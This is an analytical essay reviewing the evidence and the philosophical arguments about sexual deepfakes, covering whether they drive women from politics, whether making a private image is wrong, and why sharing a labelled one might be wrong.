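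First-hand accounts show why it is plausible that deepfakes drive some women out of politics. In *How A Deepfake Almost Ruined My Political Career*, Hunter (2024) recalls being at her grandmother's 90th birthday, three weeks before an election, when strangers began messaging her about a pornographic video. She knew she was not in any such video, but felt that her career was falling apart. She was still a politician when she gave the talk two and a half years later.

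Audits can't show how many people leave politics because of sexual deepfakes. Shultz notes that research on these deepfakes has not assessed their direct impact on democracy. His own audit covered only sitting members of parliament, so it would have missed anyone who had resigned or decided not to stand.

The survey of women in human rights, activism and journalism has a similar limitation. Newswav's headline mentions deepfakes, but online violence of all kinds was far more common among the respondents. The Nerve gives the same 6% figure for manipulated images and reports that nearly a quarter of the women had experienced some form of AI-assisted violence. If some of the women left their jobs, the survey's overall results can't show whether deepfakes were the reason.

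One experiment has tested whether explicit deepfakes of a politician deter other people from political careers. In the study of a fictitious politician, participants who saw the deepfakes were no less interested in a political career than those who saw other pictures. This is evidence against a strong and immediate effect on onlookers. But seeing an invented politician in a single survey is very different from watching a colleague go through months of abuse, and most people have little political ambition to begin with, which leaves little room for it to fall.

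The claim has better support when it comes to life online. Two of the Australian women left social media or mostly stopped posting pictures, and about one in 11 of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had stopped posting pictures of themselves out of worry about deepfakes. These accounts are self-reported, but they are hard to doubt because people said what they gave up and why.

In politics, researchers could search for deepfakes of every candidate before and after an election and record who stands again. They would have to compare women of similar prominence, because ministers and party leaders are more likely to appear in sexual deepfakes and may also be more determined to stay or closer to retirement. They could then interview those who left to find out whether the images had influenced them.

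### Whether the images make people more tolerant of sexual violence

Flynn and colleagues argue that abuse becomes more likely when people treat making sexual deepfakes as an everyday experiment. Some makers did talk this way, including one woman who said she and others "simply went onto the app and played around". *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* suggests that image generators could spread sexual objectification through society and so worsen shame and anxiety.

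The interviews can't show whether sexual deepfakes make viewers more tolerant of sexual violence, because nobody had measured people's attitudes before they first saw the images. The link that Crest Advisory found between misogynistic views and acceptance of sexual deepfakes can't show this either, for the same reason.

Research on pornography in general also can't settle whether sexual deepfakes change their viewers. Viewers of ordinary pornography can usually assume that the performers agreed to take part, but people who seek out a sexual deepfake often know that the woman did not. If the effect on viewers comes from ignoring her lack of consent, studies of ordinary pornography would miss it. They could also find an effect of violent scenes, which most sexual deepfakes don't contain.

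In an experiment, researchers could show all participants the same images, made with the consent of the people shown, but tell only half that those people had not consented. All participants would then judge a seemingly unrelated case of sexual assault. To detect slower changes, researchers would need to follow young people for years, starting before most had seen a sexual deepfake.

### Whether fakes replace worse behaviour

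Seven of the ten Australian makers had also committed image-based sexual abuse with real images, so fakes had not replaced such abuse for them. A defender of nudification tools could still argue that some men make fake nudes instead of secretly filming women or sharing real pictures of them. Nobody knows whether these ten would have committed more abuse with real images without the tools, and ten volunteers can't represent makers in general.

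A laboratory study by Demichelis and Ansani, described by PsyPost, gives a small reason for doubt. Heterosexual participants found pictures of models in underwear less arousing if they believed AI had generated them, even when the pictures were real. The researchers conclude that AI-generated images won't replace "the 'real' world". But the participants were looking at models, and someone who makes a deepfake of a woman he knows may care more about who she is than about whether the picture is authentic.

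Sexual deepfakes could also replace ordinary pornography, which need not have wronged anybody. One of the makers Mink and colleagues interviewed turned to deepfakes because he was bored with ordinary pornography and wanted something new.

The idea that fakes prevent worse behaviour could be tested when a popular tool suddenly shuts down. If the idea is right, reports of secret filming and of sharing real images should then rise more in places where the tool was widely used than in places where few people used it. But many users would probably move quickly to another tool, which would make the result unclear.

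### Whether a private image harms nobody

Several makers assumed the person depicted would never find out. John, one of the Australians, said his group "didn't really assume that it was going to come back to her", and another, Louis, said "no one's going to get hurt". Both had shared their images, as had all ten makers in Flynn's interviews, so their accounts are not evidence of what happens when an image stays private.

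An image can't cause the person depicted fear or embarrassment, or damage her reputation, if nobody but the maker ever learns of it, but the maker can't be sure it will stay secret. On Reddit, partners and relatives described finding images that the maker had kept to himself. Someone who uploads a photograph to a nudification website also gives it to the people who run the site, who could keep or leak it. The maker's behaviour may change too. He might become more intrusive towards a colleague after making nudes of her, and she would notice this without knowing the cause.

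Nobody has measured how often other people find, copy or receive sexual deepfakes that the maker meant to keep private. Only about six of the young people in Thorn's first survey had made a sexual deepfake of someone else and shown it to nobody, so researchers would need a much larger group of makers. They could ask that group anonymously every year whether anyone else had found, copied or received the images. Even a very low rate of discovery would not settle whether making the images is acceptable, because some moral objections don't depend on harm.

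### The claims and their evidence

The table sorts the parts of each claim by the kind of evidence behind them. "Shown directly" means that a study or first-hand account of sexual deepfakes supports that part, but does not establish how common the effect is.

| Claim | Shown directly | Inferred from related research | Asserted without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes harm as much as real images | Some people depicted report serious distress | Many of the reported effects are similar | The harm is equal, greater or smaller on average |
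| They cause suicide or lasting illness | Some people depicted report depression or suicidal thoughts | Some develop PTSD, as after abuse with real images | They raise the suicide rate |
| Viewers think less of the person, even knowing the image is fake | Explicit deepfakes lowered ratings of an invented politician | Some of the damage remains when viewers know | Friends and colleagues react in the same way |
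| A label reduces the harm | – | Labels reduce belief but don't eliminate it | Labels make people depicted feel better |
| People will stop believing such images | – | Reminders that deepfakes exist make people more cautious | Disbelief will end the harm |
| They drive women out of public life | Some women and teenagers post less or leave social media | Online abuse in general makes public work harder | They reduce the number of women in politics or journalism |
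| They make viewers more tolerant of sexual violence | – | People who accept the images more often hold misogynistic views | Watching them causes the change |
| They replace worse behaviour | Some makers also abuse real images | People find images less arousing if they think AI made them | Abuse would rise if the tools disappeared |
| A private image harms nobody | Partners and relatives sometimes find private images | – | Most private images stay private |

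## Is it wrong to make an image that nobody else sees?

Suppose a man downloads a colleague's picture from her public profile and uses an image model on his own computer to make a sexual deepfake of her. He looks at it, shows it to nobody and deletes it. She never finds out, and he treats her at work exactly as before. People depicted in sexual deepfakes describe harms such as the fear of not knowing who has seen the image. Most of those harms can't occur here, so if he still did something wrong, it must be for another reason.

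### The comparison with fantasy

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman pointed out that people who condemn this man usually don't condemn someone who only imagines a colleague naked. He called the problem the "pervert's dilemma". John Danaher, who also writes about the ethics of technology, analyses it in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020). To set aside the usual harms, Öhman imagined a technology that guarantees that the person depicted never learns of the image and that nobody can pass it on. The dilemma consists of three claims:

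1. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong, even under these conditions.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. Under these conditions, there is no morally relevant difference between the deepfake and the fantasy.

Each claim seems plausible, but they can't all be true. If there is no relevant difference between the deepfake and a fantasy, either the man did nothing wrong or ordinary fantasies are wrong too. Effort can't be the difference, because a detailed fantasy may take more effort than making the deepfake.

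Surveys give the first claim only partial support. Henry and colleagues found that people object less to an image kept for personal use. But respondents were not asked to assume that the image could never leak, so some may have been objecting to that risk.

Some writers defend sexual deepfakes as a form of fantasy. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) argues that research on sexual fantasy could help to "destigmatize deepfake porn", and a criminologist writing for FIPA stresses the social value of fantasies, including those that seem deviant. But even if fantasy is valuable, it doesn't follow that people may make sexual pictures of anyone they choose. They could fantasise without a picture, or generate a nude of someone who doesn't exist.

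### One image or a whole practice

To solve this, Öhman argues that the deepfake and the fantasy are alike only if we treat the man and his colleague as two isolated individuals. He borrows the idea of a "level of abstraction" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Any description leaves out some facts, and those facts may matter morally. Danaher gives the example of a racist insult. The person insulted may shrug it off, so a description of only the two individuals would show little harm, but the insult may still help to oppress an ethnic group.

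In the same way, Öhman argues, sexual deepfakes can degrade women as a group even if a particular image has no effect on the woman it shows. He considers the practice "inseparable from the systematic degrading of women as a collective identity". Mahr similarly describes sexual deepfakes as "mechanisms of gendered power". Öhman thinks sexual fantasy is different because it is a normal part of human life and doesn't depend on inequality, even if inequality influences what some people fantasise about.

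This is a better argument against the practice than against the man. Öhman accepts that no single image can be said to cause the degradation of women, and an image that only its maker saw, and then deleted, contributes even less. If the man had paid a nudification website, he would have helped finance the practice, but he used his own computer. To condemn him, Öhman would need another principle, such as that people shouldn't take part in a harmful practice even when their contribution makes no difference. Danaher adds that whether deepfakes oppress women depends on how people share them and use them as weapons, which makes the argument harder to apply to an image that nobody can share.

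In *Deepfakes at face value*, the philosopher James Kirkpatrick (2026) raises another objection by supposing that the person depicted is a rich, white, heterosexual man. He suspects most people would think that the maker wrongs this man too, and the oppression of women can't explain why. Öhman could answer that the wrong is less serious when the person depicted is a powerful man, but he would then have to admit that something other than gender inequality makes it wrong. Benn also points out that harm to women as a group doesn't explain why the woman in the picture has a complaint of her own.

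Öhman thinks his argument doesn't currently condemn a man who draws sexual pictures of women he has met, because such drawings aren't a common means of oppressing women, though they could become one. So the same drawing could be permissible in one society and wrong in another. Danaher objects that if a deepfake is wrong because it reflects and reinforces a sexist culture, the same could be true of drawings and of most pornography, including films whose performers chose to take part. He doesn't accept this broad conclusion, partly because some pornography doesn't seem to harm anyone and partly because its social meaning can change.

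### Consent to the use of a photograph

Benn tries to explain what complaint the colleague herself has. No sexual act took place in this case, so the common objection that pornography's producers abused someone to make it does not apply. Benn answers that making a sexual image requires separate consent from whatever the image shows. If the owner of a holiday flat secretly films two guests having sex, he wrongs them by making the film, even though they consented to the sex.

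For this to apply to a deepfake, the picture must be "of" the colleague. Benn thinks it can be of her because it looks like her, or because it is physically connected to her through the photograph the maker used. Likeness alone may not be enough. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a caricature of Winston Churchill, but it hasn't made a picture of him. A physical connection can be enough without likeness, since a blurred photograph of someone's feet is still a photograph of that person.

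Editing doesn't necessarily break this connection. Victorian studios slimmed their customers' waists and removed their freckles, and the results were still photographs of those customers. Editing can also create a new need for consent. Benn uses a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea, who counts material as pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. The colleague's profile picture was not pornography by this definition, but the man's version was, because he was its only intended audience and meant to use it as pornography. He therefore needed her consent before he made it, and deleting it afterwards doesn't change that.

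Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, doubts that a lack of consent fully explains why sexual deepfakes are wrong. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, hasn't consented to a deepfake of her eating an apple or playing the piano either, yet few people would think it as bad as a sexual one. So sex must be special in some way. But many people defend online sex work by saying that sex is nothing special, and Räsänen argues that they can't consistently say this while also treating sexual deepfakes as worse than other deepfakes. He presents this as an inconsistency to resolve, and doesn't defend sexual deepfakes.

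People can avoid the inconsistency if the special thing is the right to decide. A woman does nothing wrong by publishing her diary, but a stranger who secretly reads it before then wrongs her. Control over sexual images can matter just as much, whatever she chooses to do with them. Räsänen would still ask why control over sex matters more than control over other things. Benn doesn't answer this, and says only that sexual consent has special features, for example that nobody can give it for someone else.

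Benn's argument also applies to some drawings. A filter that makes a photograph look hand-drawn doesn't remove the need for consent, so the man couldn't excuse his deepfake by turning it into a cartoon. A drawing from memory is harder to judge because it involves no photograph. In a footnote, Benn leaves open whether the intention to depict someone is enough, but the article's conclusion suggests a wholly synthetic image can be objectionable if its maker meant the person to be identifiable. If so, a recognisable sexual drawing from memory would need consent too.

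Benn's argument covers only images, so it doesn't apply to fantasies or written stories. But it doesn't explain why a crude sketch of a colleague should need her consent when a long, explicit story about her doesn't. The argument may also come closer to condemning fantasy than it first appears. Benn holds that putting an ordinary bikini picture on a pornography website can turn it into pornography. A man might then need a colleague's consent to keep her unaltered beach photograph in a private folder of pornography, although he would be doing little more than fantasising while looking at a picture.

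AI models raise a further difficulty because they learn from enormous numbers of photographs. Benn accepts that if the images a model makes always remain connected to those photographs, everyone whose picture helped train it might have grounds to object to any pornography people make with it. Benn thinks the connection can become too weak, for example if a single pixel from someone's photograph sets the skin colour of a figure, but doesn't say where the limit is.

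### Authority over one's own image

Kirkpatrick tries to explain how making such an image could wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a stranger enters your house while you are out and leaves without touching anything. You never find out, but he has still wronged you, because it was up to you to decide who could come in. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick holds that this kind of authority matters for its own sake, and argues that people have similar authority over their image.

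Kirkpatrick calls this wrong "algorithmic conscription", which means using data about someone's face or body to generate acts that they did not choose to perform. He compares it to forging a cheque. If someone owes you £50 and you forge their signature on a cheque for that amount, you get only what you are owed, but you have made a decision that was theirs to make. He thinks the forgery is wrong even if you die before cashing the cheque. He also thinks it is wrong to use AI to recreate, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor willingly performed and published. The copy reveals nothing new, but the actor never authorised it.

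The cheque is an imperfect comparison, because the forger intends to pass it off as genuine. The man shows his deepfake to nobody, and he knows that his colleague did none of what it depicts. Kirkpatrick replies that the wrong doesn't depend on deception, since forging a signature is wrong even if the bank recognises the forgery. But the forger has still tried to deceive the bank. The private deepfake may be more like practising someone's signature on scrap paper and throwing it away, which hardly seems a serious wrong.

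The comparison with trespass also assumes that people may decide what others do in private with a picture they have published. That needs an argument, because it is less widely accepted than the right to decide who enters one's home. Kirkpatrick acknowledges an "intuition stalemate" here and offers his account to people who already think private deepfakes are wrong. He notes that the philosophers Story and Jenkins, who condemn sharing deepfakes, don't find it obvious that making them purely for private use is inherently wrong.

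Whether such a wrong is harmless depends partly on what "harm" means. *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* (Sturino, 2023) uses a theory in which anyone who violates a person's rights also harms that person. If the colleague has a right over her image, the man has harmed her in this sense, even though she never notices any effect.

Kirkpatrick says that painting, caricature and fantasy are permissible. He argues that an artist interprets a person through their own skill, whereas a deepfake program uses the person's features as raw material. A hobbyist may therefore paint a celebrity from a photograph, and someone may fantasise while looking at a yearbook portrait. By the same reasoning, a written story would be permissible because the writer invents the scene.

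This distinction leads to odd results. Suppose one man spends a week painting a photorealistic nude of a colleague from her profile picture, while another gets an almost identical picture from an image generator in ten seconds. Kirkpatrick's theory seems to condemn only the second man, but the colleague would probably object to both pictures. The theory also seems to condemn a woman who uses AI to put her brother's face on a film hero for a private laugh. Kirkpatrick can say that a sexual deepfake is worse because it treats a person as a tool for someone else's gratification, but a sexual painting can do that too.

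### Whether the maker invades her privacy

Koplin and Bhatia (2026), in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, argue that the man did not invade his colleague's privacy, though many people would say he did. In their view, sexual privacy protects information particular to a person, such as identifying details of her body or her sexual history. Because the AI model invents the body, the man learns nothing about how his colleague looks undressed. Guessing that someone has nipples doesn't violate their privacy either, because almost everyone has them. They also worry that calling deepfakes a loss of privacy encourages the false belief that nudification tools give access to a real person's body.

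Benn and Kirkpatrick also reject the privacy explanation. Benn writes that if the original photograph was public and not sexual, the final picture only simulates an intrusion into someone's private life.

The best reply comes from the legal scholar Tsachi Keren-Paz (2025), who argues in *Pornographic Deep Fakes* that if a subject is private, false claims about it are private too. Someone who tells the whole office the size of a colleague's penis violates his privacy even if the figure is wrong. Keren-Paz also gives a practical reason for protecting false information. If privacy law covered only true claims, a gay teenager from a conservative religious family who went to court to stop someone outing him would have to discuss whether he was gay.

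This reply works well against sharing, because the person depicted has an interest in keeping other people away from the subject. It is weaker against the man in the test case, who tells nobody anything and knows that he invented the body. Keren-Paz suggests that looking at someone's intimate image without permission may be intrusive even if the image is fake, though he calls this a harder question. He would still not hold people civilly liable for making such images only for themselves, because he regards this as a form of fantasy.

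Koplin and Bhatia think that making a deepfake is wrong even if nobody else sees it. They argue that people have an interest in how others see them, and that a vivid picture can distort someone's view of a person more than a fantasy can. The distortion could continue after the maker deletes the picture, because he may remember it whenever he sees the person it showed. But this argument depends on how the picture affects its maker, and some makers may be no more affected by a picture than by a fantasy. The argument would also apply to a realistic drawing, and perhaps to a vivid story.

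Koplin and Bhatia also appeal to the distress of people depicted in deepfakes. The colleague feels none because she never learns of the image, but it still seems disrespectful for the man to make it when he can foresee how she would react. Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* similarly argues that people who make and distribute explicit fakes fail to respect the depicted people's decisions about their own bodies. However, the colleague might also be upset to learn about his fantasies, so the argument from disrespect has to explain why he should defer to her feelings about a picture but not about a thought. Koplin and Bhatia's main answer is that the picture is more vivid, which is only a difference of degree.

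### A thought can't leak

Danaher thinks Öhman set aside the most important difference between a deepfake and a fantasy, which is that someone can share a deepfake file or use it to humiliate the person depicted. Danaher knows of no deepfake that can't be shared, and if one existed, he isn't sure he would object to it as strongly.

The man in the test case deleted his image, but he had already risked a leak. His computer might have backed up the file automatically, or a flatmate might have opened his laptop that evening. His colleague would have suffered most from a leak, and he had no right to take that chance on her behalf. The risk made his act wrong even if the image never leaked. We judge a drunk driver who gets home safely in much the same way, because he put others in danger for no good reason.

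How wrong it is depends partly on the size of the risk. Using a nudification website would have increased the risk, but the man made the image on his own computer and deleted it the same evening, so the risk may have been very small. People impose small risks on one another all the time, for example by driving sober, but almost everyone benefits from a society where people can drive. The colleague doesn't benefit from the deepfake, and the man could have avoided the risk by using his imagination.

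Drawings and stories could also leak, but some would do less harm than others. A stranger who finds an explicit story about the colleague will probably assume that somebody made it up. A sketch might humiliate her, but few people would take it as proof that she posed for it. A photorealistic painting, however much skill it took, could be almost as damaging as a deepfake if someone posted a photo of it.

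The risk of a leak can't explain why making the image would be wrong if a leak were impossible. People who think it would be wrong even then need something like Benn's argument about consent or Kirkpatrick's argument about authority. People who accept neither argument can still condemn the private deepfakes that people actually make, because the makers can't guarantee that nobody else will see them.

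Under Keren-Paz's proposal for civil law, the maker would bear this risk. People who made a sexual deepfake for themselves would owe nothing while it stayed private, but if it got out they would be liable even if they had been careful, a rule known as strict liability. Keren-Paz also sees a strong case for liability if the person depicted learns that the image exists, even if nobody has shared it. Under these rules, the man in the test case would owe his colleague nothing, but he could have had to compensate her if a thief had stolen his laptop that evening and posted the image.

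## What is wrong with sharing: identity, dignity, deception and equality

Philosophers disagree about private deepfakes, but hardly anyone defends sharing a sexual deepfake without the depicted person's consent. They disagree about why sharing is wrong, and the reason affects how to judge less typical cases. If sharing is wrong only because it deceives viewers, a clear label would make it acceptable. If it is wrong only because the person depicted suffers, sharing could not wrong the dead.

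A useful test case is a realistic sexual video of a government minister that someone posts online with "AI-generated, not real" on every frame. Every viewer understands the label, and the minister learns of the video the same day.

### Control over one's face and voice

The philosopher de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, starts from Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends, because they have wills of their own. This explains why it is wrong to ignore the minister's wishes, but not what is distinctive about doing so by using her face. To explain that, de Ruiter draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than owners of them. Other people recognise us and respond to us through our faces and voices, so someone who makes a realistic video of the minister's face interferes with how her identity takes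 shape among other people. One woman who found a deepfake of herself said she desperately wanted to say, "That's not me!"

De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation", meaning that others may not manipulate data representing their face or voice to produce highly realistic footage they would object to. The right doesn't let people control everything that others show or say about them, so it wouldn't prohibit a hostile biography or a rough sketch.

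De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. The label on the minister's video keeps it from deceiving viewers, but she would still object, so it violates her right. Consent doesn't always make a deepfake acceptable either. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose team secretly commissions a fake recording of him making inflammatory remarks about a minority, to raise ethnic tensions and win votes. He has agreed to it and everyone can tell it is fake, but the intention still makes it wrong.

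Politicians object to many things, so without a limit on which objections count, the right would give them a veto over realistic satire. In a 2018 video that de Ruiter describes, Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, until the picture splits to show that the comedian Jordan Peele is speaking. The video was a warning about deepfakes, but if Obama had objected to it, it would apparently have violated his right too. De Ruiter leaves the exact scope of the right to future work.

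### Interference with relationships

In a 2023 argument that Kirkpatrick sets out and criticises, Story and Jenkins start from people's interest in deciding what kinds of relationships they have. How others treat the minister depends on who they take her to be, which Story and Jenkins call her social identity. Someone who deliberately spreads a false picture of her changes that identity without her agreement. Story and Jenkins conclude that people have a right against others tampering with their social identity, and that distributing a sexual deepfake violates it. The wrong is "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts against sharing but a strong enough reason could outweigh it.

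This right covers less than de Ruiter's. It doesn't forbid a silly video that puts one film star's face on another in a superhero scene, because nothing important about either person's social identity changes. It also doesn't clearly forbid private deepfakes, because tampering requires an intention to alter someone's social identity, and a man who keeps an image to himself may have no such intention.

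Labelling the minister's video as fake might stop it from changing how people see her, even though the video would still be inaccurate. Story and Jenkins doubt that a label would prevent this completely, because realistic video is hard to disbelieve and an experience can influence how we treat someone even after we have forgotten it. Experiments with non-sexual deepfakes partly support them, since politicians' reputations suffered even among viewers who knew or suspected the videos were fake. But if a label did prevent every such effect, it would be hard to say what the video had tampered with.

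Kirkpatrick argues against this theory with his example of the copied pornographic scene, from which viewers would learn nothing false about the actor. On his own account, labelling a deepfake as fake makes no moral difference, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

### Being forced to respond

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes a harm that doesn't require anyone to believe the video. It retells a story, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson tells his campaign to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows nobody will believe it but wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen then imagine the rumour as a deepfake. Most people realise it is probably fake, but comedians joke about it and journalists hint at it until the politician has to call a press conference.

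Rini and Cohen call this "illocutionary harm", from the philosophical term for acts we perform by speaking, such as promising or denying. The politician may also be embarrassed or lose votes, but Rini and Cohen think forcing someone to speak is a separate wrong. They compare it to the self-criticism that Chinese citizens had to write under Mao.

Because of the label, the minister doesn't have to deny that the video is real, but reporters may still ask how she feels about it or whether she will sue, and they may treat her silence as an answer. However, politicians often have to discuss things they would rather avoid, as when an accurate report of corruption forces a minister to speak. Rini and Cohen count only "illegitimate" pressure as a harm. Deception can explain why the pressure is illegitimate, but when everyone knows the video is fake, posting it must be wrong for some other reason,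 so illocutionary harm can't be the whole explanation.

Rini and Cohen also fear that someone could use many slightly altered videos to make a person doubt her own memory, which they call "panoptic gaslighting". They cite an experiment in which people signed false confessions after seeing doctored footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Panoptic gaslighting is the most speculative harm they describe, and labelling the videos as fake would prevent it. It could affect a woman who can't remember a night out and receives a sexual video supposedly filmed then.

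### Treating a person as sexual material

According to the argument from dignity, the maker and the sharer wrong the minister by how they treat her, whatever the audience believes. She is entitled to be treated as someone with a will of her own. The video shows her as a body that does whatever its maker wants, and the person who posts it presents her to others that way.

Rini and Cohen call this "virtual domination". They note that users of the first deepfake forum asked for particular actresses in particular sex acts as casually as people order pizza toppings. A face swap combines one woman's face with another woman's body, and the desires it appears to show belong to neither woman. Rini and Cohen think even people who accept ordinary pornography should recognise this as wrong, because performers in ordinary pornography can at least choose to take part.

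Labelling an image as fake doesn't weaken this argument. Mahr even suggests that the falseness of such images reveals the imbalance of power, because the maker can invent something degrading and attach it to a woman's public identity against her will. The label just makes it explicit that the maker has done this.

The argument is less clear about how serious the wrong is. A man who tells a crude sexual joke about the minister also treats her as sexual material, but most people would think the video much worse. To explain the difference, a defender of the dignity argument probably needs something like de Ruiter's claim about the importance of a person's face, or the claim that a realistic video degrades her more thoroughly than words do.

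### Women as a group

Öhman's argument that sexual deepfakes degrade women as a group is hard to apply to an image that nobody else sees, because such an image contributes almost nothing to the wider practice. A public video contributes more because it reaches an audience, and other women can see what happened to the minister.

Mahr calls this "visual coercion", the use of images to force a role on someone. Mahr considers it a form of what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called symbolic violence, in which words and images reinforce one group's power over another. Women politicians, journalists and activists are frequent targets, and Mahr argues that the images punish them for being visible in fields that men dominate. On this view, the minister's video also wrongs women who have never met her. Nobody has shown that such videos reduce the number of women in politics, but the argument doesn't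 depend entirely on that, since a racist poster can wrong the people it insults even if none of them moves away. Labelling the video would not make it less insulting.

As with private deepfakes, the equality argument gives much less reason to object to sharing deepfakes of men, and Räsänen rejects it on this ground. But someone can hold that every sexual deepfake wrongs the person it shows, and that those of women are wrong for an additional reason.

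### Deceiving the audience

In *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, Flattery and Miller (2024) hold that someone acts dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a setting where people expect facts. In their main example, Chuck replaces an actor's face in a pornographic film with that of Dana, a public figure, and posts the result on a forum, hoping that some viewers will think it is real.

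Chuck falsely portrays Dana as having had sex with Bob. He also gives a false impression of what her body looks like, and falsely suggests that someone filmed her with her knowledge and consent. The deepfake also misrepresents Bob, who performed in the film, but not with Dana.

Someone who shares Chuck's video believing it is real deceives others but isn't dishonest, though sharing it may be wrong for other reasons. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the same analysis to a fake video of a politician laughing at racist jokes. Dishonesty therefore can't explain why a sexual deepfake seems worse than any other kind.

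Flattery and Miller think a label probably makes sharing honest if the person who adds it means to prevent deception and believes it will. Chuck would still be dishonest if he added a label to obey the law while hoping to fool some viewers. He would probably also be dishonest if he released the video publicly, expecting others to crop the label out of their copies. If the label on the minister's video was sincere, whoever posted the video meets both conditions, because the label stays on every frame and everyone understands it.

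This doesn't make it acceptable to post the video. Flattery and Miller point out that an honest act can be wrong, just as a dishonest one can be right, such as lying to the Gestapo to protect Jews in hiding. On their analysis, posting a sexual deepfake without a label adds dishonesty to the wrong of posting a labelled one.

### Dead people and non-sexual fakes

The table applies each argument to the minister's video, to the same video made after her death, and to an unlabelled fake of her eating an apple. Where philosophers haven't discussed a case, the table gives the answer their premises suggest.

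| Argument | Labelled sexual video | Same video after her death | Unlabelled apple video |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Ruiter's right over face and voice | Wrong, because she would object | Wrong unless her family agrees | Wrong if she would object |
| Story and Jenkins's right over social identity | Wrong, unless a strong reason outweighs it | Depends on how long ago she died | Not wrong |
| Rini and Cohen's illocutionary harm | Wrong if it forces her to respond | Not wrong | Wrong only if it forces her to respond |
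| Dignity | Wrong | Probably wrong | Not wrong |
| Equality | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Flattery and Miller's account of dishonesty | Probably honest | Probably honest | Dishonest |

De Ruiter would ask a dead person's next of kin because they are best placed to know what that person wanted. Some people leave instructions. The actor Robin Williams, for example, used his will to prohibit commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. A deepfake can be just as dishonest when the person it shows is dead, and Flattery and Miller consider even a museum's friendly deepfake of Salvador Dalí greeting visitors partly dishonest.

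### Whether sexual deepfakes are worse than others

Most people would think the labelled sexual video is far worse than the apple video. Räsänen thinks people who accept online sex work can't defend this ranking, because it treats sex as special. He adapts the argument from David Benatar, who claimed in 2002 that people who accept casual sex can't fully explain why rape is so wrong.

One reply, from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, is that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen says the best explanation for this is again that sex is special. But the comparison with a secretly read diary suggests that what matters may be who decides, which doesn't count against selling sexual videos of oneself.

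Rini and Cohen give an example that is closer to sexual deepfakes. In 2001 a tabloid published photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, before de Rossi had spoken publicly about being a lesbian. Taking the decision to come out away from someone is a serious wrong, even though there is nothing wrong with being a lesbian or saying so, and coming out can be admirable. It would also have been wrong to make a deepfake in which de Rossi announced it. So it can be seriously wrong to impose something on a person even if it is nothing to be ashamed of and would be harmless if they chose it themselves. This seems to be the best answer to Räsänen. It doesn't fully explain why sexuality matters more than what someone eats, but a plausible reason is that sexuality affects people's closest relationships and their safety.

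Another reply is that a sexual deepfake, unlike an apple video, can ruin someone's reputation. Räsänen answers that nobody should think less of a woman for having sex on camera, so the wrong would depend on other people's prejudice. He imagines a deeply racist society in which a fake video of two people of different races talking would damage their reputations. He says that if making that video seems no worse than making one of two people of the same race, this is because the wrong lies in the society's racism.

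That isn't convincing if the maker knows what will happen. Someone who knowingly exposes a person to racist abuse by making a video has done something worse than someone who makes a harmless one, even though the prejudice is other people's. Räsänen's better objection is that most people would still condemn sexual deepfakes in a society where they damaged nobody's reputation. Reputation can explain part of the difference between the minister's two videos, but someone who thinks the sexual one would be worse even in that society has to appeal to dignity, equality or control over one's sexuality.

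### Satire and free expression

Critics who would limit these arguments appeal mainly to freedom of expression. The Garrison Center's *Deepfake Porn is Creepy, Disgusting … and Speech/Expression* accepts that the images are repellent but insists they are a form of speech. It responds to Nina Jankowicz, a former American official who discovered that she was the subject of deepfake pornography and complained that some makers think they have created "art or a legitimate work of parody".

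A labelled video of a minister is a good example for the critics. Democracies protect rude and unfair depictions of politicians because otherwise the powerful could decide how others may mock them. Deception might justify an exception, but viewers of a labelled video know it is fake.

This is mainly an argument about what the state may punish, and people can have a legal right to do something wrong. But it also affects which moral arguments can support a law. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the legal scholar Sobel surveyed American laws and bills and found that many of the bans on sexual deepfakes don't require any intention to deceive, and that a disclaimer is no defence. Lawmakers therefore can't justify these bans simply as laws against deception, and have to appeal to something like dignity, equality or control over one's image.

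Supporters of such laws also appeal to human rights. A writer in the New Statesman criticises lawmakers who treat fake pornography as a free speech issue, pointing out that the European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits "inhuman or degrading treatment". Free expression isn't the only right involved, but courts apply this prohibition only to treatment above a certain level of severity, and the writer doesn't show that a labelled video would reach it. *Whose Reality?*, a study of "anti-woke" opinion leaders between 2018 and 2024, finds that they championed unrestricted speech when deepfakes targeted women, minorities or political opponents, and that their views on consent were inconsistent. This is a reason to doubt those speakers, but it doesn't refute the argument for free speech.

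Satire is harder to dismiss because it can make a political point. Suppose the minister has campaigned to ban pornography, and a satirist mocks the campaign by putting her in a labelled pornographic video. Story and Jenkins could say that the value of the satire might outweigh the wrong to her, but the right de Ruiter defends seems to leave less room for this. Kirkpatrick would let the satirist draw the scene but not generate it from data about the minister's face.

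Kirkpatrick's distinction would restrict satirists little in most cases, because a drawing or a written sketch could make the same joke about the minister's campaign. It would restrict them more if the work depended on realism. For example, an artist might make a sexual deepfake of a minister who refuses to act against such deepfakes, to show her how easily anyone can become a target. Even then, the artist could show the public how easy it is by making a deepfake of himself.

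## What takedowns, reporting and criminal law have achieved

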